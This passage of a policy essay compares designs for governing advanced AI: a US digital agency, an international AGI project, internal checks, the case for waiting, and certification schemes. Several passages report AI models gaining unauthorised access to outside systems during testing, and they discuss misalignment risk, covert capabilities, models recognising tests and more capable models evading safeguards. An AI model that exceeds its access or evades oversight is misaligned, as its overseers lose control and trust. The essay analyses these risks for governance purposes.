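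Other agencies are already responsible for some of this work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, handles both competition and consumer privacy. AI Now Institute, a research organisation, expects that a new AI agency would need either to take over projects and responsibilities from existing agencies or to agree on how to work with them. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) treat the overlaps with the FTC, the communications regulator and the national standards institute as an open question. They also ask how the agency might work with state attorneys general and state regulators, so the proposal would centralise federal oversight without necessarily ending state oversight.

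One argument against a new agency, made in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, is that AI systems are tools and existing regulators already have authority over most of the places where people use them. A medical regulator can judge an AI that reads X-rays, for example. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* counters that decisions by separate regulators, each for its own industry, do not add up to a national policy. This reply is most convincing for general-purpose models, which belong to no one industry. Existing regulators also may not want the job. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that his agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

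Several technology executives have endorsed a different kind of central body, a self-regulatory organisation. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the Authority works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version would have no such laws or agency until Congress provided them.

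Congress has been slow to act on proposals for a digital regulator. Lenhart and Ramzanali's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) covers more than 20 publications and bills that propose or analyse one for the US. They include a 1991 call for a data protection board and a 2016 plan for an agency that would keep algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Members of Congress have introduced the same bill for a digital privacy agency four times, in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2026. In September 2026, two senators reintroduced a 2022 bill to create a Federal Digital Platform Commission, according to Keith's *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’* (2026). So the slowness that Cihon and colleagues found among nations can also affect a single legislature.

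A US Supreme Court decision in June 2026 has made the agency's independence more doubtful. A 1935 precedent had allowed Congress to protect the members of some agencies from dismissal without cause. The court overturned it by six votes to three and upheld President Trump's firing of an FTC commissioner, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the court left the governors of the Federal Reserve protected, according to Techdirt's *independent agencies*. Unless the courts made a similar exception for AI, a president could presumably dismiss the heads of a new AI agency for decisions he disliked.

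This weakens the case for one federal agency but does little to support having several, since the president could dismiss the heads of them all. It better supports having overseers outside the president's control, such as state agencies. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes a related case for spreading power over AI beyond the executive branch, citing the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic. Even so, a federal agency would have to follow a statute and defend its decisions in court, neither of which anyone could require under the informal deals of June 2026.

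### An international AGI project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a coalition of democratic countries, including the United States, build AGI together and ban all other frontier training on their territory. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. His plan would centralise development, and to a large extent oversight too, since the countries running the project would also decide what anyone else could build.

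MacAskill favors a single project mainly because even a short monopoly would let it slow down or pause for a few months when AI began to improve very rapidly, and hold back dangerous uses. A project run by the US government alone could have the same monopoly, but it might let one country or one leader dominate the rest. MacAskill thinks a coalition is safer because each member would demand protection against the others. He considers a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible, partly because the Security Council could deadlock it.

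MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that a group of countries set up in 1964 to share communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important in making advanced chips. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Other countries could buy in later. A country that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access to the AI and a share of the equity, while one that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

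The coalition's voting rules would give the other members only limited power to restrain the United States, its largest member. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight, so any four of them could stop it from deploying a model. But the others could never pass anything against its wishes, such as a pause, because together they would hold less than half of the votes.

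MacAskill only tentatively favours the project. He worries that such an unusual arrangement might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence or let competitors catch up, and that the project would concentrate power. He calls his list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. His draft treaty is temporary, to avoid making a poor design permanent. Members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

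Another drawback of the plan is that it would bring AGI sooner, as MacAskill accepts. He wants the project to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down later. If the members then failed to agree on a pause, they would have brought the danger forward without any gain in safety.

### Checks inside one body

A single project has no competitor to expose its mistakes, so its designers have to build criticism into it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government could do this if it took direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether the government should take control.

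She proposes seven features. The first is a set of channels for reporting bad news to the leadership. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue for them anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. The second is a procedure for pausing work, which either technical staff or leaders could start in an emergency. At planned checkpoints, work would continue only after the developers had made a positive case that it was safe.

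Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also have a division to track rival countries and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model, a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements, and a plan to limit how much authority AI systems had over the project's own research.

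Checks like these have one clear advantage over outside overseers: better access to information. Auditors within the project could see a model during training, while an outside body often has to wait for the developer's report. Warnings could also travel faster. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a system for urgent intelligence that US agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

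Internal checks work only while the people in charge allow them to. A director who wants to hide a problem may be able to reassign the auditor, raise the threshold for reporting or ignore the objection. A board that gets its powers from Congress is harder to ignore, but after the Supreme Court's decision a president might be able to replace its members. Internal checks are therefore probably more useful against honest mistakes than against leaders who mean to abuse the project.

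MacAskill's safeguards are meant for that second danger. The project's data centres would stand in several countries, half of them in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two-thirds. These measures would operate within one project, but they are in effect checks between bodies, because separate governments would control them and the project's director could not cancel them with an order. The protection would be incomplete, since the project normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and the other governments would have to notice a takeover in time to use the switches.

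The United States once tried to separate the promotion and regulation of nuclear power within a single agency. The Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs, and in 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director to keep the two apart. Critics still complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new agency. This is only one case, from an industry that changed far more slowly than AI. But it suggests that an AGI project's auditors should report to someone other than its director, such as Congress or another member government, and have a budget that the director cannot cut.

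## The case for waiting

The designers of an AGI project need some idea of what it will build and how it could go wrong before they can decide where its auditors should report. Some people think nobody knows enough about AGI to make such decisions yet. They may mean that it is too early to govern AGI at all, or only that governments should not yet divide the work among several bodies. Someone who held only the second view could still support giving one office temporary powers over frontier developers now.

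### Who thinks it is too early

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (a free-market think tank in Washington), makes a detailed case against governing AGI now. He warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. He wants them to answer three questions in order. Is AGI scientifically possible, and if so, when? Would its risks be existential, moderate or absent? Could any policy reduce those risks at a reasonable cost? Only then, he argues, should a government choose between prevention, which mostly means regulation, and resilience, which means letting markets make society richer and so better able to cope with whatever happens.

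Broughel sets out eight combinations of answers. Resilience is the better choice in four, and either choice could be better in the other four, so he makes resilience the default. But in the four cases that favor resilience, AGI is impossible or harmless, or no policy would work. Where AGI is dangerous and policy could help, his framework leaves the choice open. He also accepts strict oversight of harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. He therefore argues that governments should wait for evidence before acting.

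A few participants in an international survey took a similar view. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, collected answers from more than 220 people in late 2023 and presented them in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). One participant wrote that no global model would work until AGI was a mature technology with well-understood dangers, and that for now the best anyone could do was track it and attempt some certification. Most participants disagreed and thought AGI needed both national and global governance.

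In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence called the need for global governance "irrefutable" but thought it was too early for an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. It instead proposed a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue twice a year.

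Hardly anyone has argued in print for the narrower claim that it is too early to divide the governance of AGI. The closest is a comment in the Millennium Project survey that a UN agency needs only one division for AI. Cihon and colleagues also advised waiting, but before centralising governance.

One could argue that having several overseers is worthwhile only if the division between them matches the ways oversight is likely to fail. Nobody knows yet whether AGI will come from one company or ten, whether the worst danger will be misuse, loss of control or a seizure of power, or which tests would give warning of it. Once a body has staff, a budget and allies in the legislature, it is hard to abolish. On this view, governments should begin with something simple and add bodies when they know what each one is for.

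The case for waiting is weakest in assuming that governments can easily divide a body later. A sole agency may resist giving up staff and powers, just as separate agencies may resist a merger. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, continued both to promote and to regulate nuclear power for years after critics objected.

### Limited systems and existing agencies

If AI systems are still too limited to do catastrophic harm, an overseer with powers to prevent catastrophe would have little to do. It would cost money and might justify its existence by regulating things that do not need regulation. Meanwhile, existing agencies could deal with the harms that AI already causes.

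IBM made the case for existing agencies in 2023, after several people at a US Senate hearing called for a new AI regulator. In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, and that the road safety regulator should oversee self-driving cars for the same reason. She also expected that a new agency would take years to create and would complicate the existing overlaps between regulators.

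Montgomery wanted Congress to fund AI expertise at existing agencies, set up a central office to advise them, and pass a law protecting people's data, so she was not asking lawmakers to wait. Her plan would leave oversight divided among many agencies, which makes it an argument against a single new body, not against division. But if one agency failed, the others would provide little backup, because each would cover its own industry.

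Her plan also depends on her view that AI's risks arise where people come into contact with the technology. That view fits a faulty car better than a frontier model that does damage before anyone has put it to use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. A railway or road regulator would have had no reason to inspect those tests.

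### The line between narrow AI and AGI

The Millennium Project asked its participants about a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI. Several of those who commented predicted that the divisions would overlap, that it would be unclear which should take a new case, and that jealousy would slow both. One pointed out that the definitions might keep changing. Another suggested a single division employing both kinds of expert, so that colleagues could settle disagreements among themselves. But opinion was split, and in answer to a different question, 49% of participants gave one of the two highest scores to a clear distinction between governing AGI and governing narrow AI.

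The boundary between narrow and general AI has already started to blur. The survey question put frontier models in the division for narrow AI. Less than two years after the survey closed, the Millennium Project's leader, Jerome Glenn, described AI agents and general-purpose AI in The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) as a grey area between the two. By then, staff hired to oversee narrow AI would have been responsible for systems that the other division could reasonably claim.

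An AI agent might be able to keep a company's accounts, write its software and plan its laboratory experiments, but often fail at work that takes several weeks. The body for narrow AI might treat the agent as a set of tools and require a separate test for each use, while the body for AGI might treat it as one general system and ask to inspect it before the developer trained its successor. The developer would probably support whichever body demanded less, and might replace the agent with a newer one before the two bodies settled their dispute.

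The difficulty of telling whether a model counts as AGI is a good reason not to divide oversight between narrow AI and AGI, but it does not apply to the other ways of dividing it. Two bodies with the same task would both examine a model whether or not it counts as AGI. A body that writes standards can also work with one that carries out inspections without settling the question. A single agency created only for AGI would have the same difficulty, because it would need to know when its authority began. A threshold based on computing power, like California's, would avoid part of the problem.

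### Too few experts

Few people can judge a frontier developer's safety claims, and several overseers would have to share those people. In October 2026, three people wrote one of the main outside assessments of Anthropic's safety case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claims on behalf of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

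Suppose a country has 30 qualified inspectors and a thorough inspection takes ten of them. A single body could inspect three models at once. Three bodies with ten inspectors each could do the same only if each inspected a different model. To catch each other's mistakes, all three would have to inspect the same model, and the country could then inspect only one model at a time.

Governments could share experts without sharing authority. Montgomery's advisory office would help every agency but would not regulate anyone, and the UN's scientific panel could give the same evidence to many governments. But overseers who all took advice from the same experts might repeat the same errors.

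The shortage is a reason to start small, but waiting will not necessarily end it. Inspectors learn partly by inspecting, and a body cannot train them until it exists. More staff would not solve every problem either. The METR review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so a team of 30 with the same access would have had to rely on it too.

### Early structures harden

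Early decisions about institutions can long outlast the reasons for them. Cihon and colleagues give an example from environmental treaties. A European and North American agreement on air pollution set targets and timetables for cutting emissions. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol borrowed this approach, and those of the Kyoto Protocol borrowed it from Montreal. Most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges this way. A poor choice about how to govern today's AI could likewise shape the governance of AGI, even under a different treaty.

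Broughel worries about something similar within countries. Agencies tend to add new rules without repealing old ones, and large companies can afford to comply with the accumulated rules more easily than small ones. Caution can also lead to deaths. He gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years.

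However, the absence of a public body can become permanent too. Until a government sets its own standards, developers choose which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable. Investors, customers and staff get used to those choices, which a later overseer may find hard to change. Broughel himself lists regulation failing to keep pace with AI among the risks.

The danger that a poor design will harden counts at least as much against a single new body as against several, because a country with only one agency has nothing else to fall back on. The scarcity of experts is a reason to prefer one body, which could keep them all together. If today's systems are too limited to need new overseers, that is an argument against a single new body too. Someone who relies on all four arguments would therefore have to oppose the new US agency and the international AGI project as well, or explain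 why only divided governance should wait.

### Watching before restructuring

Cihon and colleagues, who want to see how the existing bodies perform before anyone centralises, suggest that researchers watch them for three things.

The first is conflict between rules or goals, as when one body requires developers to publish the details of a security flaw and another forbids it. The second is coordination, which includes joint projects, formal contacts between bodies, and rules that reinforce one another. New York's decision to bring its frontier AI law into line with California's would count in favour of the existing arrangement. The third, which Cihon and colleagues call "catalyst", is whether the bodies fill gaps without being told to. They named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence as two subjects that international law did not clearly cover in 2020.

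Researchers would measure these things by surveying experts and officials, mapping which institutions cite each other, and using software to search large numbers of rules and meeting records for contradictions. The OECD's AI policy observatory or a coordinating board of UN agency heads could review the results regularly and publish them for governments to debate.

The scheme would give governments better evidence than an impression that there are too many bodies or too few. But Cihon and colleagues do not say how much conflict would justify a change, so governments that disliked the results could keep monitoring indefinitely. Bodies that agree may also be governing badly, since five overseers with the same inadequate rule would have no conflicts and would appear well coordinated.

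The scheme is also limited because it tracks institutions, while the need for new ones depends mostly on what AI systems can do. The UN advisory body's plan for a "watching brief" would help address this. Experts would watch for emerging developments, the scientific panel would commission research on whether the world needed an agency, and governments would use the policy dialogue to tell each other about serious incidents. Part of this now exists. The policy dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the new scientific panel was due to present a preliminary report.

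### How limited AI systems are

The case for waiting was easier to make in 2023, when Broughel and Montgomery wrote, than it is now. One measure of the change is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real, previously paid freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

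In the same month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported less favourable results. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded their work by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

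The two results are compatible because a freelance project usually has a clear brief and a finished product, whereas much of Epoch's work consists of deciding what is worth finding out. Together, the results suggest that AI can now do a large share of well-defined work but is still unreliable where the job depends on judgement. AI systems therefore remain limited, but the best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and new institutions usually take years to set up.

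Neither test measures danger directly. A model that writes mediocre research reports may still be very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The public also sees the strongest models late, if at all. In July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model.

METR's October review bears more directly on danger. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

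We can think of the risk as the product of three chances: that a model tries to do something catastrophic, that it is able to, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The overall chance is then 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the other two chances stay the same, the overall chance rises to 1 in 200. Bringing it back down to 1 in 20,000 would take better alignment or safeguards. But the safeguards might become less effective, because a more capable model may be better at evading them.

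Anthropic's assessments have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, although it thought the evidence might still support "very low". It first argued that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Among other limitations, it acknowledged that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

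AI's limited capability may well keep the risk low today, but it is the protection that developers are working hardest to remove, so it is a poor reason to put off building institutions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The main reply to the case for waiting is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

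In one of his examples, an early twentieth-century British royal commission thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from unsealed roads. Regulators could have shaped the technology easily then, but they would have targeted dust rather than crashes, congestion or pollution. The dilemma therefore supports early action, because a technology becomes harder to change later, but it also supports delay, because early regulators may target the wrong problem.

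Waiting could be unusually harmful with AI. The UN advisory body declined to recommend an agency, but it noted that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge. Broughel uses the early debates about global warming to argue that governments should establish the facts first, whereas the advisory body cites climate change as a tragic case of one generation leaving the risks to the next.

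Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the advisory body, now want to move faster. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call for a blueprint for an international AI agency. The agency would support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and provide a place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. They would let a coalition of willing countries begin without the United States and China, because waiting for everyone to agree "would mean paralysis".

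Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. By that standard, how easily a new institution can be changed or closed matters more than how many institutions there are. A legislature could give a second team of inspectors a five-year mandate and let it lapse if the team found nothing that the first had missed. Meanwhile, the experiment would produce evidence about whether division helps, which nobody can get by waiting. A permanent treaty organisation would be much harder to undo, whether it was the only one or one of several.

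### What would end the waiting

Anyone who wants to wait should be able to say what they are waiting for. The survey participant wanted to wait until AGI was a mature technology. That would be too late, since people would already depend on it and might have suffered its worst effects. Broughel asks for proof that a problem is substantial and usually systemic. That is a reasonable test for biased hiring software, which does its damage case by case, but a catastrophe could be the first proof that a frontier model was dangerous.

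The UN advisory body's suggestions are more useful because some describe events that would come before the harm. They include the possible development of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the release of systems untraceable to any person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The first might already apply, depending on how one interprets the break-ins of 2026. The models reached real systems outside their tests, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, so they did not have to defeat a working barrier. Member states would decide whether to act, and those with leading AI companies would have reasons to say that the threshold was still some way off.

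Developers have more precise thresholds, but these are not much better as public triggers. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers automated research and development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company did not adequately support its February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this second review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report.

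The public could not check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even with the evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so a trigger could depend on an outside reviewer's finding without requiring a company to reveal its secrets.

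One possible trigger follows from the October review. Governments could agree in advance to set up stronger oversight as soon as independent reviewers could no longer give the models' limited capabilities as the main reason for rating the risk as low. This trigger would not require a definition of AGI, and it might be met before any disaster. But the reviewers would need regular access to unreleased models and the right to publish their findings without a developer's veto, so governments would have to create some oversight before they could safely wait to create more.

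## The case for several bodies under one coordinator

Governments that create oversight one piece at a time end up with several bodies whose work has to fit together. Some people would keep the bodies separate but make one office responsible for coordinating them. They hope to keep specialists and more than one judgement while avoiding long-lasting contradictions like the one over HFCs.

Developers have their own reasons to want this arrangement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes companies that cannot tell which principles and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. It cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

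Bengio's umbrella organisation would have coordinated laboratories. Two groups of researchers published detailed designs for coordinating oversight between countries in the summer of 2023.

### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that countries might need to do together and groups them into four possible institutions. Its authors include Bengio and several people who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models these institutions would deal with.

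A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. But that panel has far more research to review. 234 scientists wrote one recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. The Commission would need to protect its experts from governments that wanted particular findings. The UN's new scientific panel now does some of this work, although slides from the Millennium Project (2026) quote the panel's chair, Bengio, as regretting that it has no working group on AGI.

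An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check whether they comply. The checks could range from countries' own reports to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues doubt that it could write standards fast enough, since a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would build or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, similar to what Gavi does with vaccines. However, a general-purpose model useful to a hospital may also be useful to a terrorist, and a country without reliable electricity or trained staff may gain little from access.

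An AI Safety Project would work like CERN, giving leading researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI safer. But it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and those companies might refuse to share their models for fear that somebody would copy them.

Ho and colleagues suggest two mergers. They call the Commission and the Safety Project an "obvious pairing", because the Commission reviews research and the Safety Project produces it. The Collaborative could also take on the Safety Project's work, since it would probably do safety research anyway. Ho and colleagues do not discuss the risk that, after the first merger, the Commission would depend on companies for access to models and might hesitate to criticise those companies.

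Neither merger involves the Governance Organisation. It would be wise to keep the body that checks developers separate from a Collaborative that might itself be a developer, though Ho and colleagues do not state this as a principle.

The four institutions would support each other. For example, the Commission's findings could guide the Governance Organisation's standards, and countries that accepted the standards could receive the Collaborative's AI as a reward. But Ho and colleagues do not put any institution in charge of the others. If the Commission warned of a danger, nobody could make the Governance Organisation write a standard for it. Their plan explains well how to divide the work, but it leaves most of the coordination to goodwill.

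### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving a coordinator more influence by linking its decisions to trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them. National regulators would license developers. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

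A certified country would require three kinds of licence. The first would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations as an example, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and expect regulators to adjust the figure as training methods improve. The second would cover companies that train such models, and the third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

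The coordinator's decisions would matter because certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the weaker version of the plan, each government would choose whether to pass such laws. In the stronger version, a country would have to pass them to be certified, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

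Suppose a company in a certified country wants to train a large language model. It already has a company licence, which it got by showing that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past. It tells the national regulator how it will train the model, on what data and on which computers. The company or an outside evaluator then assesses the risks.

The company rents chips from a licensed data centre, which has to report that a customer is training a frontier model. The regulator can therefore compare two accounts of the same training run. Before release, the regulator decides who may use the model and what the company must do to keep the weights secure. A carmaker in another certified country then builds the model into its cars and exports them to all the other certified countries.

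The International AI Organization has examined only the regulator and has not tested the model. It checked whether the country's laws meet the standards and whether officials can enforce them.

Two years later, its auditors find that the regulator has been approving models without reading the test results. The government does nothing, and the country loses its certificate. Other members stop importing products that contain the country's AI, and perhaps stop selling it chips. The carmaker has to replace the model or lose most of its export markets. The developer can still operate at home, but it loses its foreign customers because of its regulator's negligence, even if it followed every rule.

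The threat of this loss would give companies a reason to want a competent regulator, which is one of the plan's strengths. The penalty would be harder to apply to software than to cars, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, because a chatbot used over the internet doesn't pass through customs. Members would also have to decide what to do about models that a company trained while its country was still certified.

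A country could recover its certificate by fixing its system, probably with help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then trained staff there to resolve a significant safety concern.

### How well certification might work

Trager and colleagues base their plan on the bodies that coordinate aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. ICAO, the aviation body, sets standards and audits countries but does not license pilots or ground aircraft. National authorities can then refuse flights from countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved over those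 75 years, so ICAO accounts for only part of the decline.

The money-laundering example is harder to interpret. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates the effort, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that a coordinator can persuade countries to change their rules, but not that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues accept is difficult to measure.

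Powerful countries also agree more about aviation safety than about AI, and some might use the certifying body to learn about rivals' technology. This risk is smaller if national regulators inspect their own countries' companies, because most trade secrets then stay in the country. But it also means that only one overseer would examine each model. The coordinator might discover that a regulator was generally careless, but it would not catch a careful regulator's mistake about a particular model.

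Countries too small to build their own regulator could ask the International AI Organization to monitor their companies. This would save money, but when the organisation judged those countries' systems, it would be judging systems that relied on the organisation's own inspections. A separate team, or another country's regulator, would have to check that work. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration already makes this kind of outside check by independently assessing whether other countries meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards.

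The trade penalty would work best on countries that depend on the other members more than those members depend on them. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up most of the world's leading AI models or relax their rules. Trager and colleagues warn that, in the stronger version, if a few key markets left, the resulting cascade could end the automatic penalties or the whole agreement.

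A similar division of work is possible within one country if the national government sets minimum standards and the states enforce them.

### What the Millennium Project's survey found

The Millennium Project also asked its survey participants to rate five models for governing AGI worldwide. The model closest to having several bodies under one coordinator gave the main role to a UN agency for AGI but left some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the WTO and the UN Development Programme.

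The survey was a "Real-Time Delphi", in which participants can read each other's comments and change their own answers until the deadline. The questions were based on earlier interviews with, and statements by, 55 AGI experts. The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but about a third of them answered no questions.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Respondents |
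|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI | 51% | 19% | 179 |
| UN agency for AGI, with some functions in other UN bodies and the WTO | 47% | 25% | 184 |
| Decentralised emergence of AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

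The columns show how participants rated each model's effectiveness. The remaining participants chose "50/50". Some shares are slightly off because the Millennium Project rounded them before adding. For example, the top model's 51% represents a majority of one, 90 of 179 participants.

The Millennium Project recruited participants through its branches around the world and its other contacts, not by random sampling. It also posted an invitation online, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), with an access code that any reader could use. It sought AGI experts, lawyers, diplomats, politicians, ethicists and futurists, and told people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. The participants included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, as well as consultants, officials and two science fiction writers.

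Europeans made up 39% of participants and North Americans 22%. Latin America accounted for 19% and Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, for 17%. Only 3% came from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population. About three-quarters of those who gave their gender were men.

Even if the sample had been random, each share would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance could explain much of the ten-point gap between the top and bottom models. The ranking also depends on how the answers are scored. If "very low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 5, the averages all fall between 3.1 and 3.4, and the bottom two models swap places.

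A more basic problem is that the models are not alternatives, and participants did not have to choose between them. A UN agency could supervise the computing centres, for instance, and a participant could rate both highly. Decentralised emergence is mainly a way of developing AGI, while the two-division proposal is a way of organising an overseer and depends on the disputed boundary between narrow AI and AGI.

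In the ratings, none of the models convinced much more than half of the participants, and the supervised computing centres had the most opponents. The comments are more useful on coordination. One participant thought that the UN agency and its partners would have "too many agendas". Another wanted rules for handling disagreements between members, with a time limit for deciding. A third recommended the aviation model, in which countries keep their own rules and licences and the UN coordinates them.

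There are no newer ratings. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), published in August, combines the same survey with the earlier interviews and five scenarios for 2035. The survey's organisers have not treated the results as a mandate for a UN agency. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* explains that Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, later chaired an expert panel on AGI at the request of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel called for an international certification system and a UN convention, but only for a feasibility study of an agency.

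### The coordinator's dilemma

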